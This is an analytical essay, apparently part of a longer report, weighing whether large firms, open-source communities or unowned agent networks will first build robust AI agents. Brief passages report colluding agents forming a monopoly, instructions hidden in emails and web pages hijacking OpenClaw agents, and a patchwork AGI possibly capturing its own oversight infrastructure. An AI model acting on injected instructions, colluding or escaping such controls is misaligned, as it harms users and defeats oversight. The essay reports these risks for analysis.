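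He was right that outsiders would copy new ideas quickly. Zemlin (2025), in *We Have No Moat*, cites Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for writing research reports. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published an open version a day later, and five other groups had their own versions. Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, concedes that Hugging Face's version was close but not yet comparable. We also learn little from a quick copy about who would have built the original first.

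The commercial predictions have been less accurate. Customers still pay for closed models, and developers of open-weight models still build large ones. OpenAI has published some weights, as the memo urged, but it keeps its leading models closed. The memo also contained a reason to doubt its own argument. Meta had paid to train the model that set off this activity, and Sernau named Meta the clear winner because outsiders were improving its technology for free.

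### Cheap experiments, copying and choice

The memo's argument about many cheap experiments applies better to harnesses than to models. Can Bölük, a security researcher, gives an example in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026). Bölük maintains oh-my-pi, a modified copy of Mario Zechner's open-source harness Pi, and changed only the tool that models use to edit files. Codex's tool requires a patch in OpenAI's own format. Claude Code's tool requires the model to reproduce the old text exactly, including spaces. Bölük's tool shows the model a short code beside each line, computed from the line's contents, and the model uses these codes to specify which lines to change. If the file has changed since the model last read it, the codes should no longer match, and the harness rejects the edit.

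Bölük planted small bugs in files from React, a popular programming library, and gave 180 such tasks to 16 models, three times each. The benchmarking cost about $300. The new tool matched or beat exact replacement for most models, and Grok Code Fast 1 went from 6.7% with the patch format to 68.3% with the new tool. That jump looks less dramatic given that the patch format was OpenAI's and Grok is another company's model. The bugs were also simple, so the test provides little evidence about jobs that take a day.

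Anyone may copy such a fix into another harness. Bölük adds that no vendor will tune its harness for a competitor's model, while volunteers use many models and fix the failures they run into. *SoL-Pi* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) offers a check on how well this works. The group, most of whom are at NVIDIA, ran six existing harnesses with the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the 51 public tasks of the EdgeBench benchmark.

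| Harness | Average score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Pi | 44.8 | $1,339 |
| Oh-My-Opencode | 38.5 | $2,678 |
| Codex | 34.7 | $1,787 |
| OpenCode | 29.6 | $3,422 |
| Oh-My-Pi | 26.9 | $1,832 |
| OpenSquilla | 24.5 | $1,243 |

Using OpenAI's model, Pi beat OpenAI's own harness, Codex, by ten points at three quarters of the cost. This counts against the view that co-training a model with its harness is decisive. But the other four outside harnesses averaged about 30, below Codex, and Bölük's modified copy of Pi scored 18 points less than the original. Volunteers' changes evidently do not always combine to make a better harness. A community can tolerate many mediocre harnesses if its members can identify a good one, although the top score on a single test tends to overstate how good that harness is.

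Users of an open harness can also change models. FitzGerald (2026), in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, notes that OpenClaw users can switch with a one-line command. OpenClaw stores memories and activity logs on the user's own machine, in files that a person can read, correct or delete. Users who move to a better model keep these files, along with their email and calendar connections. FitzGerald concludes that lock-in is a choice by the agent's maker. The new model may still make poorer use of the old notes, as happened with the Codex-trained model that kept adding memory tags another harness could not read.

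The freedom to switch also depends on the companies that sell the models. According to Bölük, Anthropic blocked the open-source harness OpenCode from using Claude through Claude Code subscriptions, saying that OpenCode had reverse-engineered a private interface. Google disabled Bölük's Gemini account, apparently because of the edit-tool benchmark. Using an open-weight model removes this risk, but the model may be weaker.

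### Whether an agent needs a single owner

Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist at IBM, said on the company's podcast that OpenClaw challenges the belief that autonomous agents must be vertically integrated, with one provider controlling the model, memory, tools, interface and security. She said useful agents could also be "community driven". FitzGerald makes the same point about the market, noting that Xiaomi, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and NVIDIA all launched products similar to OpenClaw, and that NVIDIA built its own directly on OpenClaw's framework.

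Both arguments show that a modular agent can work and attract users, but neither includes a measure of how often it finishes a long job correctly. Both authors also see security as a weakness. Attackers have stolen data through malicious add-ons to OpenClaw, and have hidden instructions in emails and web pages that take over the agent when it reads them. FitzGerald writes that the provider of an integrated agent can defend the whole system, while users of a modular one must do more of that work themselves. El Maghraoui thinks vertical integration remains important in fields where security matters most. She expects the agents that last to have a "hybrid integration", with modular parts that developers can connect closely where they need to. Her view fits Christensen and Raynor's theory fairly well, since today's agents are furthest from good enough in security-critical fields.

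FitzGerald also worries about access to other companies' platforms. Meta blocked rival AI assistants from WhatsApp until competition authorities in Italy and the European Commission intervened. A community could build an excellent harness and still be unable to connect its agent to the services people want it to use.

### A thousand teams against five firms

Many teams that are each unlikely to succeed can together have a better chance of producing a robust agent than a few stronger teams. If n teams work independently and each has probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The same formula gives pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds.

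If 1,000 small teams each have a 0.5% chance of finding a robust design, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995^1000, or 99.3%. If five large firms each have a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The teams as a group are more likely to succeed, even though each firm is 40 times as likely to succeed as each team.

The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If each team's chance is 0.1%, the combined chance falls to 63% and the firms lead. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to tell 0.1% from 0.5%.

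Independence matters just as much. Suppose the 1,000 teams all start from one of 20 popular harnesses and make the same basic choices as everyone else who uses it. They then have about 20 real attempts between them, and their chance drops to 9.5%. If all of them copy a single design, it is 0.5%. To match the five firms they need about 223 independent attempts. Free copying therefore works in both directions: it spreads a good idea once somebody has found it, but it can also leave too few people looking anywhere else. (The firms may resemble one another too. If all five pursue the same plan, their combined chance is 20%.)

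If success requires training that only the five firms can afford, each small team's chance is zero, and a million teams would do no better than a thousand. Someone unsure whether such training is necessary can multiply the teams' 99.3% chance by the probability that harness work alone is enough, which is what the two camps mostly disagree about. If the firms' chance stays at 67% either way, the teams are more likely to succeed only if that probability is at least 68%.

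A successful team still has to convince others that its design works. If 1,000 teams each have a 0.5% chance of success, we would expect five to succeed. If 1% of the failed designs also happen to do well on a public benchmark, about ten of them will look successful too, and someone must pay for the longer tests needed to tell them from the real successes. Maintainers of open projects already have trouble reviewing what they receive. In *Open Source and the Future of AI*, their account of a Linux Foundation meeting, Carter and Hermansen (2026) report complaints about large numbers of AI-written code changes that lack a human developer's judgement and experience.

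The formula also leaves out time. A 99.3% chance that some team succeeds eventually is compatible with a firm succeeding a year earlier.

### Automated search over harnesses

Programs can now do much of this searching, which might multiply the efforts of small teams or give the advantage to whoever has the most computing power. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, describe a simple version of the loop:

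1. A coding agent looks through the code, scores and full run records of the harnesses tried so far.
2. It works out why they failed and writes one or more new harnesses.
3. A program runs each new harness on a set of practice tasks.
4. The code, records and scores go into the same folder, and the loop starts again.

A typical search tries about 60 harnesses. On a text-classification problem, the median harness reached 50.0% accuracy when the agent could read the full records and 34.6% when it saw only code and scores. Some of the harnesses also work with other models. One for mathematics problems improved accuracy by an average of 4.7 percentage points on five models not used in the search.

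Lee and colleagues used Claude Code with a closed model to write the new harnesses, but small teams may not need a frontier model for that job, since diagnosing a batch of failures is easier than doing the whole task. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey by two Google employees, describes experiments in which models with 32 billion parameters or more proposed updates to prompts and reusable instructions about as well as frontier models did.

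The search itself can be very cheap. In *SelfSearch*, Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) had an agent rewrite its own code for ten generations, using no benchmark tasks, only records of its earlier attempts to improve itself. The search cost $4.03 and produced a harness that solved 82.0% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash. That tied with Codex, the best of nine harnesses in a public comparison that used the same model and settings. With less reasoning and tighter limits, however, the same harness solved only 73.0%, compared with 65.2% for the agent it started from.

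A small team could afford the other reported costs. *MESH-Harness* (2026) reports that searching and testing on four workloads cost about $167, compared with $195 for Meta-Harness. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), an automated search adapted a harness so that a small model matched a large one on a budget-approval task at 8% of the cost.

It is less certain whether such searches find better designs. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared one search method with trying each task five times, on an equal budget. Without access to the benchmark's tests, the model had to pick its own best attempt. Repeated attempts then averaged 72.3% across three models, while the evolved harnesses averaged 67.4%, slightly below the harness they started from. With access to the tests, repeated attempts scored 82.0% and the harnesses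 69.7%, but that comparison is unfair to the harnesses because a user seldom has a perfect grader to pick out the successful attempt. A good harness also keeps helping after the search ends, while repeated attempts need the same computation every time.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues found an exception in long games with unfamiliar rules and frequent feedback. Revising the harness for each game beat repeated refinement with a fixed harness by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on EdgeBench's games. This is encouraging for harness search in general because these games are closer to the long, varied work that a robust agent must handle, though they are also more expensive to run.

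That expense is the best reason to think automated search will favour the rich. Suppose a team tests 60 harnesses on 50 tasks, five times each, or 15,000 runs. Running the SelfSearch agent with DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about 2.6 cents per Terminal-Bench task, so the whole search would cost about $400. Running Pi with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $26 per EdgeBench task, so the same search would cost roughly $390,000. Some of the difference comes from the more expensive model, but longer tasks use more tokens with any model, and anyone who wants a robust agent has to test it on long tasks more than once.

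Small teams cannot safely save resources by testing on only a few tasks. Shah and Kathrotia describe an unrestricted search that got the best score on its practice tasks, gained almost nothing on unfamiliar ones, and more than doubled the tokens used per task. To avoid this, a team needs a separate set of tasks that the search doesn't use, and more runs to test each change on them.

Liu and colleagues began with 152 ideas and tested them in more than 3,000 runs across 535 environments. They kept four changes, one of which lets the model request an edit and the test that follows it in a single step. Together, the four changes cut Pi's cost on EdgeBench by a third, while its average score fell from 44.8 to 42.0. Because the group was looking for savings, its results don't show how much more capable the same budget could have made the agent. But they illustrate how a community can gain from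 a rich firm's research. NVIDIA's researchers built on a volunteer's harness, then described changes simple enough for other volunteers to copy. Volunteers couldn't benefit in this way from a firm that kept its discoveries secret.

### The comparison with Linux

Zemlin argues more broadly that open-source software has developed faster than closed software for decades, and that the same will happen in AI. Linux, the open-source operating system, is the usual example. A contributor can change a few lines, rebuild the system on an ordinary computer and test the change. Maintainers merge the good changes, and the next contributor starts from the improved version.

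Harness development works similarly, and AI companies already depend on open-source tools. Carter and Hermansen report that PyTorch, an open-source library for building and training models, supports over 90% of AI research. They also note that open-source communities seldom consist of volunteers alone. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block contributed the founding projects of the Linux Foundation's new body for agent software.

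The comparison fails when the agent needs a better model. Contributors cannot build a frontier model by sending in a few lines each, because training one is a single enormous expense that somebody must pay before anyone knows how good the result will be. Sernau's memo offers LoRA corrections as a solution, since they are cheap and developers can stack them to produce any kind of change in the weights. The stacking claim is mathematically true, but corrections trained separately by strangers may not work well together or match what a new training run would have taught the model.

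In Zemlin's own example, Stanford researchers spent about $30 turning an open model into a reasoning model that nearly matched o1 on mathematics problems, using 1,000 worked examples and 26 minutes of training. As he acknowledges, the model they started from had cost far more. Participants at the Linux Foundation's meeting asked for funding so that open projects would have enough tokens and computing power to keep up with proprietary models. Without that funding, volunteers can improve their harnesses every week, but they have to wait for somebody with a large budget to train a stronger base model and publish the weights.

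## The case that general ability will arise in networks nobody owns

General ability might come from many limited agents that pass work to one another, rather than from one very capable agent as in the first two cases. A city can similarly build a hospital that none of its residents could build alone. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. In a patchwork AGI, only the network as a whole would have that ability.

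### How a patchwork could form

The hypothesis starts from the uneven skills of today's agents. A model may reason at PhD level on a hard problem and then make a silly mistake on an easy one. Harnesses add to the unevenness, because tuning one for a particular field may make the agent worse at everything else. A frontier model also costs more than most jobs justify, so customers often choose a cheaper specialist that is good enough. The result is many agents, each with strengths the others lack.

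Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that four agents produce together:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the job and asks agent B for the raw material.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends.
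5. Agent A combines everything into a summary.

The group can write a report that none of its members could write alone. But the members mostly lack tools, and a single agent with a search engine, a document reader and a place to run code could now do the whole job. The example also has an orchestrator, agent A, whose owner directs the work. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork of agents might work without an orchestrator if agents could look each other up in a directory or buy each other's skills in a market.

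The weaknesses of single agents are also a weaker reason to expect a network than they used to be. In 2025, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could only manage software tasks that would take a person less than three hours. The best agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The argument for a network therefore depends more on price, and on tools and data that different owners don't share.

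A patchwork AGI might also arrive without anyone noticing. Abilities could accumulate slowly, or a better orchestrator could suddenly get much more out of agents that already exist. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve many kinds of tasks their members can't solve alone. They accept that there may be no clear moment of arrival, which would make it hard to say whether a network or a single agent got there first.

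### Finding other agents and handing over work

An agent should delegate a subtask if hiring a specialist costs less than doing the work itself, including the cost of finding the specialist, briefing it and checking its work. If agent A can analyse the figures for $1.00 and agent D charges $0.40, delegating saves money only if these extra costs, which economists call transaction costs, total less than $0.60. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse while transaction costs are high, and to grow very quickly if common standards bring them close to zero.

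Two protocols already reduce them. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, lets many harnesses use the same connection to a tool or database. A program that offers tools lists what each one does and what input it needs. Connecting 50 harnesses to 200 tools separately could take 10,000 integrations. With the protocol, each harness and each tool adds support once, for a total of 250 implementations.

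Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to other agents. An agent publishes a machine-readable card that describes its skills and gives its address. Another agent can read the card, send the first agent a task, and receive progress reports and results without seeing the first agent's prompts, memory or tools. In the financial example, agent B could reach a database of filings through the Model Context Protocol, and agent A could use A2A to find agent C and send it the documents.

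Neither protocol verifies that an agent is as good as described on its card or that its answer is right, so agent A would still have to decide whether to trust agent C's revenue figure. The protocols make it easier to find and brief a specialist, but checking its work may be as hard as before.

### Safeguards for a network without an owner

Tomašev and colleagues argue that the first AGI could plausibly be a patchwork of agents and that safety researchers have neglected this possibility, but they don't predict it will happen. Most safety methods assume that one developer can test a system and fix it before release, but a patchwork could form from agents whose developers never tested them together.

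They propose four layers of protection, starting with the design of the market in which agents trade. Agents would work inside a sandbox with controlled access to the internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure. Each would have a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on high-risk work, an agent would put down a deposit, which it would lose if it behaved maliciously or negligently. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity rose suddenly.

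The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent, such as resisting malicious instructions from other agents and allowing overseers to stop it along with any work it has delegated. In the third, people and automated monitors look for sudden jumps in what groups of agents can do and for tight clusters that might be turning into an "intelligence core". The fourth is outside rules on liability, insurance and the concentration of computing power.

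Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is still a research agenda. Somebody would also have to run the register of identities and the circuit breakers, and the researchers warn that powerful people or the patchwork itself could capture that infrastructure. A market whose operator can pause all trading isn't fully decentralised, so the safer version of the network would have something close to an owner.

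### Goertzel's designed network

Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, wants to build a decentralised system. His open-source project OpenCog released its first code in January 2008. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes its successor, Hyperon, as mostly a rewrite from scratch.

Hyperon's memory is the Atomspace, a store of knowledge made of nodes and links. Programs written in Hyperon's own language, MeTTa, are kept there too, so the system *OpenCog Hyperon* describes can rewrite its own programs as well as its facts. Several other components work on the same store. Probabilistic Logic Networks draw conclusions from uncertain statements, MOSES evolves small programs by testing variations, and ECAN allocates attention among items. Neural networks handle other kinds of learning. This design is much closer to Soar and ACT-R than to a language model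 in a loop, though Goertzel wants to run it on many people's machines, coordinated by a blockchain called ASI:Chain.

Goertzel argues in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* that the safety of open or closed development depends on seven "hinges", and that Hyperon does well on them.

| Hinge | Question | Goertzel's answer for Hyperon |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does AGI need giant computers that governments can find and limit? | No, scattered ordinary machines are enough |
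| Observability | Can people see what the system is doing? | Yes, they can read its knowledge and reasoning |
| Takeoff | Will self-improvement be gradual or sudden? | Nobody knows, but people can follow small, readable changes |
| Forkability | Can someone run a copy alone for their own purposes? | They can copy the code but not the live network |
| Lead-scaling | Will the whole network stay ahead of breakaway groups? | Yes, because more participants improve it faster |
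| Offence and defence | Does an early lead help attackers or defenders more? | Many participants can find and repair harm, but can't recall a released virus |
| Stewardship | Do those in charge want what is good for people, and are they competent? | Shared governance should help, though rich participants could capture it |

Goertzel's conclusion is about which route is safest, but his chokepoint and lead-scaling claims also bear on which arrives first. If ordinary machines are enough, large firms lose much of their advantage in computing power. Goertzel thinks they will be, partly because Hyperon can use learning methods in which each part of a neural network adjusts to nearby signals. But Hyperon can make giant computers unnecessary only if it reaches AGI without them, which is the point in dispute. The lead-scaling claim also needs evidence, because new participants may bring errors and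 spam as well as useful knowledge, and popular commercial products also improve as they gain users.

Goertzel acknowledges other weak points. An attacker might need only a brief lead in one field, such as biological weapons, and a determined state might rebuild the network's advantages for itself. Fair governance of the network is also still a goal.

OpenCog's record since 2008 gives little reason to expect it to reach general ability first. It has supported academic research and supplied software for Hanson Robotics' humanoid robots, including a model of emotions. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) shows that Goertzel was already working on Hyperon by March 2021. He now says that the infrastructure can run at scale and that the team is "not far from" outperforming large companies' models in some practical ways, which implies that it hasn't done so yet.

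Hyperon's most accessible product is OmegaClaw, which Goertzel describes in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* as the first that an ordinary person can chat with. It rebuilds the basic design of OpenClaw in MeTTa and uses the Atomspace as its memory. Goertzel reports that OmegaClaw agents are remarkably good at revising their own code, but he gives no success rates on long tasks. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, he warns that tuning dozens of AI components at once inside one agent would be intractable, and he plans to improve a small "hive" of OmegaClaw agents step by step. Hyperon's developers have evidently not yet joined the parts into one dependable agent.

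### An experiment with a small economy

Nobody can yet test a worldwide network of agents, but *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small group could organise itself through prices. The idea comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices let people use knowledge that no central planner could collect.

Each agent in their system has a prompt that sets when it acts, another that sets what it does, a fixed bid and some money. All the agents in an economy run on the same model, whose weights never change. At each step, every agent judges whether it can help, and the next action goes to the highest bidder among those that can. That agent pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the house if it is the first. The last agent to act receives the reward for the finished task.

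Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 3 and a verifier bids 4, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 and receives 3, the executor pays 3 and receives 4, and the verifier pays 4 and receives 10. All three make a profit, although only the verifier gets a reward from outside. If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses 4. A verifier that keeps accepting bad work will go bankrupt, and the agents before it will lose their buyer.

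Agents also pay rent. The system may replace a bankrupt agent with a corrected version, and it makes slightly altered copies of the richest agents. A new agent bids just above its competitors, which guarantees it at least one trial.

| Test | Economy, average | Economy, best run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, with Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9% for one unrestricted agent |
| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0% for one agent with every tool |
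| Scientific research | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% on average for another self-improving system |

In mathematics, the economy did worse on average than the single agent, although Qi and colleagues emphasise its 57.0%. The financial and scientific tests had only 20 tasks each, so the average lead in finance amounts to one and a half tasks. Two engineering problems provide better evidence. In designing how a chip should run a neural network, the economy averaged 39.3 for energy use multiplied by running time (lower is better), compared with 43.1 for a single agent using the same model. In planning data transfers between cloud providers, its average cost was 673, compared with 930 for an established program that evolves code.

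The auctions may not have been the main reason for these gains. In the financial test, removing them lowered the average from 52.5% to 48.0%, but the average fell to 33.5% when the researchers stopped copying rich agents and to 26.0% when they stopped correcting failed ones. Most of the benefit in that test seems to have come from rewriting prompts by trial and error, much like the automated harness searches that a single firm or volunteer can run.

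One result does support the case for specialists. Qi and colleagues added a generalist agent to the financial economy and gave it access to every tool, expecting it might take over. It multiplied briefly and then shrank back to one agent, while some specialists grew to between five and eight.

The economy had no manager during a task, but Qi and colleagues owned it and chose the starting roles, the rent and the rewards. Changing the rent or rewards in the mathematics test lowered the average. An open network would also contain strangers with their own aims. According to Qi and colleagues' own analysis, an agent that bids more than its work is worth eventually goes bankrupt, but colluding agents can survive, and even form a monopoly, if they take in enough money from outside.

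### A mathematical argument for specialists

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue on theoretical grounds that groups of specialised agents are a better path to AGI than one ever-larger model. Their first argument is that a single model falls into an "average trap" because it must use one set of weights for every task. Suppose a model had only one adjustable weight and two equally important tasks, one that worked best with the weight at 0 and one at 2. Training would settle on 1, and the model would do worse at each task than a specialist.

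Their second argument concerns data. In a standard worst-case analysis, a learner facing a problem with D independent dimensions needs data proportional to ε^(−D) to reduce its error to ε. Halving the error therefore takes 2^D times as much data, or about a million times as much if D is 20. If a router can divide the problem among specialists that each face 5 dimensions, halving the error takes 32 times as much.

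The comparison favors the specialists because it assumes that somebody has already divided the work sensibly, while the single model is trained without any information about the problem's structure. Large models can discover such structure during training. With enough weights, one model may also find a setting that suits both tasks, which would remove the average trap. Some models already send different inputs to different internal "experts", and Liao and colleagues accept that this rests on the same principle as their own proposal.

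They also accept that more agents can make a system worse. A router makes more mistakes when it has more specialists to choose from, so they expect the total error to fall at first and then rise as the number of agents grows. Their formula gives that result only if dividing the work further keeps making each part simpler. Otherwise the error rises from the start. Even if the whole argument is right, it doesn't address ownership, and two of their examples of successful agentic systems, Codex and Claude Code, belong to OpenAI and Anthropic.

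### Shared models and shared mistakes

Specialists are most useful when they know different things and make different mistakes, but many agents run on the same few families of models. Suppose five agents vote on an answer and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right about 94% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if they all make the same errors. In that case, the other four votes add cost without improving accuracy. In the financial example, a checker that runs on the same model as agent C may misread the table in the same way.

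Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that specialisation in today's groups of agents is "often superficial". Developers usually give one general model different prompts, and the group gains mostly by working in parallel. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much more intelligent a group of identical models can become than its members. Qi and colleagues' engineering results suggest that such a group can sometimes solve a problem better than a single model, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of having several agents from that of rewriting their prompts.

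Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in shared models, because copies of one model are less likely to work at cross purposes. Their similarity also makes it harder for them to catch one another's errors. A network of models from many developers would make more varied mistakes, but its members might also misunderstand each other more often.

### The cost of coordination

Each handover adds a step that can fail. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and no errors are fixed, the five-step financial report is right only 77% of the time. Agents could check each other's work, but in the failed multi-agent runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the agents usually ignored evidence that something had gone wrong.

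Larger groups also have more to communicate. Three hundred agents form 44,850 possible pairs. An orchestrator reduces this to one connection per agent, but all the information then passes through it, creating the bottleneck Qi and colleagues hoped to avoid with prices. Sequential steps also limit the gain from adding agents. If they make up a fifth of a job, no number of agents can finish it more than five times as fast as one.

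These problems don't rule out a patchwork, since companies have similar ones and still achieve things that no employee could alone. But they mean that adding agents won't by itself produce a robust system.

### Groups of agents with one owner

A firm can have most of the benefits of a network without giving up control. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can run up to 300 agents on one job, and Anthropic runs far more on its internal platform. A firm can train its agents to work together, let them share memory, and replace any that perform badly. It doesn't need deposits or reputation scores to protect its agents from one another.

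The economist Ronald Coase explained why firms exist by comparing the cost of organising work internally with the cost of buying it on the market. Cheap communication between agents reduces both. Tomašev and colleagues note that an AI coordinator could deal directly with every agent, without layers of managers, and Genewein and colleagues think central direction might work well for the same reason. These lower costs could therefore lead to larger firms as easily as to networks nobody owns.

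An open network has a clearer advantage when a job needs things that no single firm controls. Moonshot can run more copies of its agent, but they can't read a hospital's records or operate a factory's machines without permission. If the hospital and the factory prefer to run their own agents, an outside agent will have to ask those agents for help.

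## Who built memory, planning and execution first so far

By December 2026, no agent had clearly become robust at memory, planning and execution together, so none of the three predictions had yet come true. But developers had been building the individual functions since at least 2022, and the dates of that work show who contributed what.

| Date | System | Maker | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
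| October 2022 | ReAct | Researchers at Princeton and Google | A model that alternates reasoning with actions |
| March–April 2023 | AutoGPT and BabyAGI | Individual developers, open source | Programs that turn a goal into subtasks and work through them |
| April 2023 | Generative Agents | Researchers at Stanford and Google | Simulated people who search and summarise their memories |
| October 2023 | MemGPT | Researchers at UC Berkeley, open source | A model that moves text in and out of its own context window |
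| March 2024 | Devin | Cognition, a start-up, closed | A coding agent sold as a software engineer |
| March–April 2024 | OpenHands and SWE-agent | Volunteers and Princeton researchers, open source | Open coding agents |
| February 2025 | Claude Code | Anthropic, closed | A coding agent from the developer of its model |
| April–June 2025 | Codex CLI and Gemini CLI | OpenAI and Google, open harnesses | Similar agents with public code |
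| November 2025 | OpenClaw | Peter Steinberger, open source | An always-on assistant that people reach through chat apps |
| February–March 2026 | Hermes Agent | Nous Research, open source | An assistant that writes its own skills |

These systems were early and influential, but somebody may have built an obscure version of any of them sooner.

### Planning and delegation

ReAct had a model write a line of reasoning, take an action, read the result and repeat. AutoGPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, put a similar loop into a program that anyone could download. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first viral demonstration of an autonomous agent. On each turn, AutoGPT prompted GPT-4 to write its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command, such as a web search. Users could approve every command or let the loop run by itself.

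BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, focused on the task list. One prompt carried out the next task, another added new tasks based on the result, and a third reordered the list.

Both programs showed that a model could plan, but they often repeated steps or drifted from the goal. Planning became more dependable mainly because reasoning models overcame the weakness Herd had identified. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025.

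Open frameworks did much to spread planning and delegation among businesses. Li and colleagues list AutoGen for conversations between agents, CrewAI for teams with assigned roles, and LangGraph for workflows that save their state. These were not purely community efforts, since AutoGen came from Microsoft. Li and colleagues report that 400 companies, including Uber and JPMorgan Chase, were running LangGraph in production by late April 2026. However, a programmer defines the graph of possible steps in a LangGraph workflow in advance, and so does some of the planning for the agent.

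### Lasting memory

Generative Agents put 25 simulated people in a small town and gave each one a dated list of observations. Before a character acted, the program retrieved memories that were recent, important or relevant. From time to time, the model also generated broader conclusions from the list and added them to it.

MemGPT is modeled on operating systems, which move data between small, fast memory and a large, slow disk. Its context window acts as the fast memory and a database acts as the disk, and the model calls functions to move text between them. AutoGPT could already save text outside the context window, so no single project clearly invented lasting memory. University researchers contributed a large share of the ideas, some of them working with colleagues at Google.

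The most widespread form of memory is simpler, with Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Hermes all keeping notes in text files. The older research still influences how some of them decide what to keep. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* credits Generative Agents and a 2025 paper on "sleep-time compute", in which a model processes information while the user is away. Founders of Letta, a company that grew out of MemGPT, co-wrote that paper. The idea therefore passed from a university to a start-up and then to a volunteer project.

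### Sustained execution

Coding agents were the first to attempt long jobs on a large scale, and a closed product started the rush to build them. Cognition announced Devin in March 2024 and reported that it solved about 14% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a test that Princeton researchers had published the previous year. Within days, volunteers began an open alternative called OpenDevin, later renamed OpenHands. In early April, the Princeton group released SWE-agent, which solved about 12% of the full test using GPT-4 Turbo.

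SWE-agent owed much of its success to the commands it gave the model. Its file viewer showed 100 lines at a time so that a large file would not fill the context window, and its editor rejected changes that broke the program's syntax. Outsiders do this kind of harness design well, but SWE-agent ran on OpenAI's model. It also failed seven times in eight, so it was still only a demonstration.

The agents that programmers came to rely on for longer work arrived the next year, from the companies that trained the models. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025. OpenAI followed with Codex CLI in April and Google with Gemini CLI in June, and both published their harness code. This order fits SemiAnalysis's judgement that Anthropic was first to get a model and harness right as one product. For coding, the record supports the view that large firms built dependable agents first, but not that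 they must keep their harnesses secret.

Large firms also abandoned agents that did not work out. The Decoder's *Google and Meta race to build personal AI agents* reports that Google closed Project Mariner, its experimental browser agent, on 4 May 2026 and moved the technology into Gemini. Google had already taken staff off the project to work on an answer to OpenClaw.

### OpenClaw's first year

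Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer and founder of the PDF software company PSPDFKit, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025. Li and colleagues describe it as a weekend project. It ran on a Mac, took instructions over WhatsApp and used Claude to carry them out. Steinberger first called it Warelay and later Clawdbot, a play on Claude. When Anthropic raised trademark concerns, he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, then OpenClaw a few days later.

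OpenClaw runs continuously as one program on the user's computer. Apps and browsers reach the agent through a server called the gateway, which adapters connect to chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. A message starts the usual loop of tool calls, which run with the permissions of the user's account. In an example from OpenClaw's version 2.0 announcement, the user's brother asks which iPad the user bought for their father. The user tells the agent to answer him, and it finds the receipt in the user's email and sends the reply.

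The agent can also start work without a message. Every 30 minutes, according to the United Nations University (UNU), it reads a checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md and either contacts the user or records that nothing needs doing. Users can extend the agent with skills, which are folders of written instructions for a particular task, sometimes with code. By April 2026, ClawHub, the project's public marketplace, had more than 40,000 skills, according to Li and colleagues.

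Few of these parts were new. The loop resembles AutoGPT's, and the memory files resemble Claude Code's. Steinberger's main contribution was combining them in an assistant that people could reach through an app they already used and that could act without a new request each time. Li and colleagues credit OpenClaw with making autonomous agents accessible to non-technical users for the first time.

After two quiet months, the project gained 60,000 stars (public bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub within four days of its final name change. Less than three months after the first code change, Willison counted 196,000 stars, 600 contributors and 10,000 code changes. Li and colleagues reported more than 360,000 stars, 1,800 contributors and three million monthly users by late April.

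### The creator leaves and the project grows

In mid-February 2026, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. Meta had also tried to hire him. He wrote on his blog, steipete.me, that he wanted to build "an agent that even my mum can use". He said this would require more thought about safety, as well as access to the newest models and research. He had spent the previous week in San Francisco talking to the major laboratories, which showed him unreleased work. He could have built a company around OpenClaw, but he had already spent 13 years on another company and thought OpenAI was the fastest way to reach everyone.

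This counts somewhat against the community case, because the person behind the most popular open agent decided that the next step required a large firm's resources. But he was also explaining why he had taken a job, and his reasons were more about wide use than invention.

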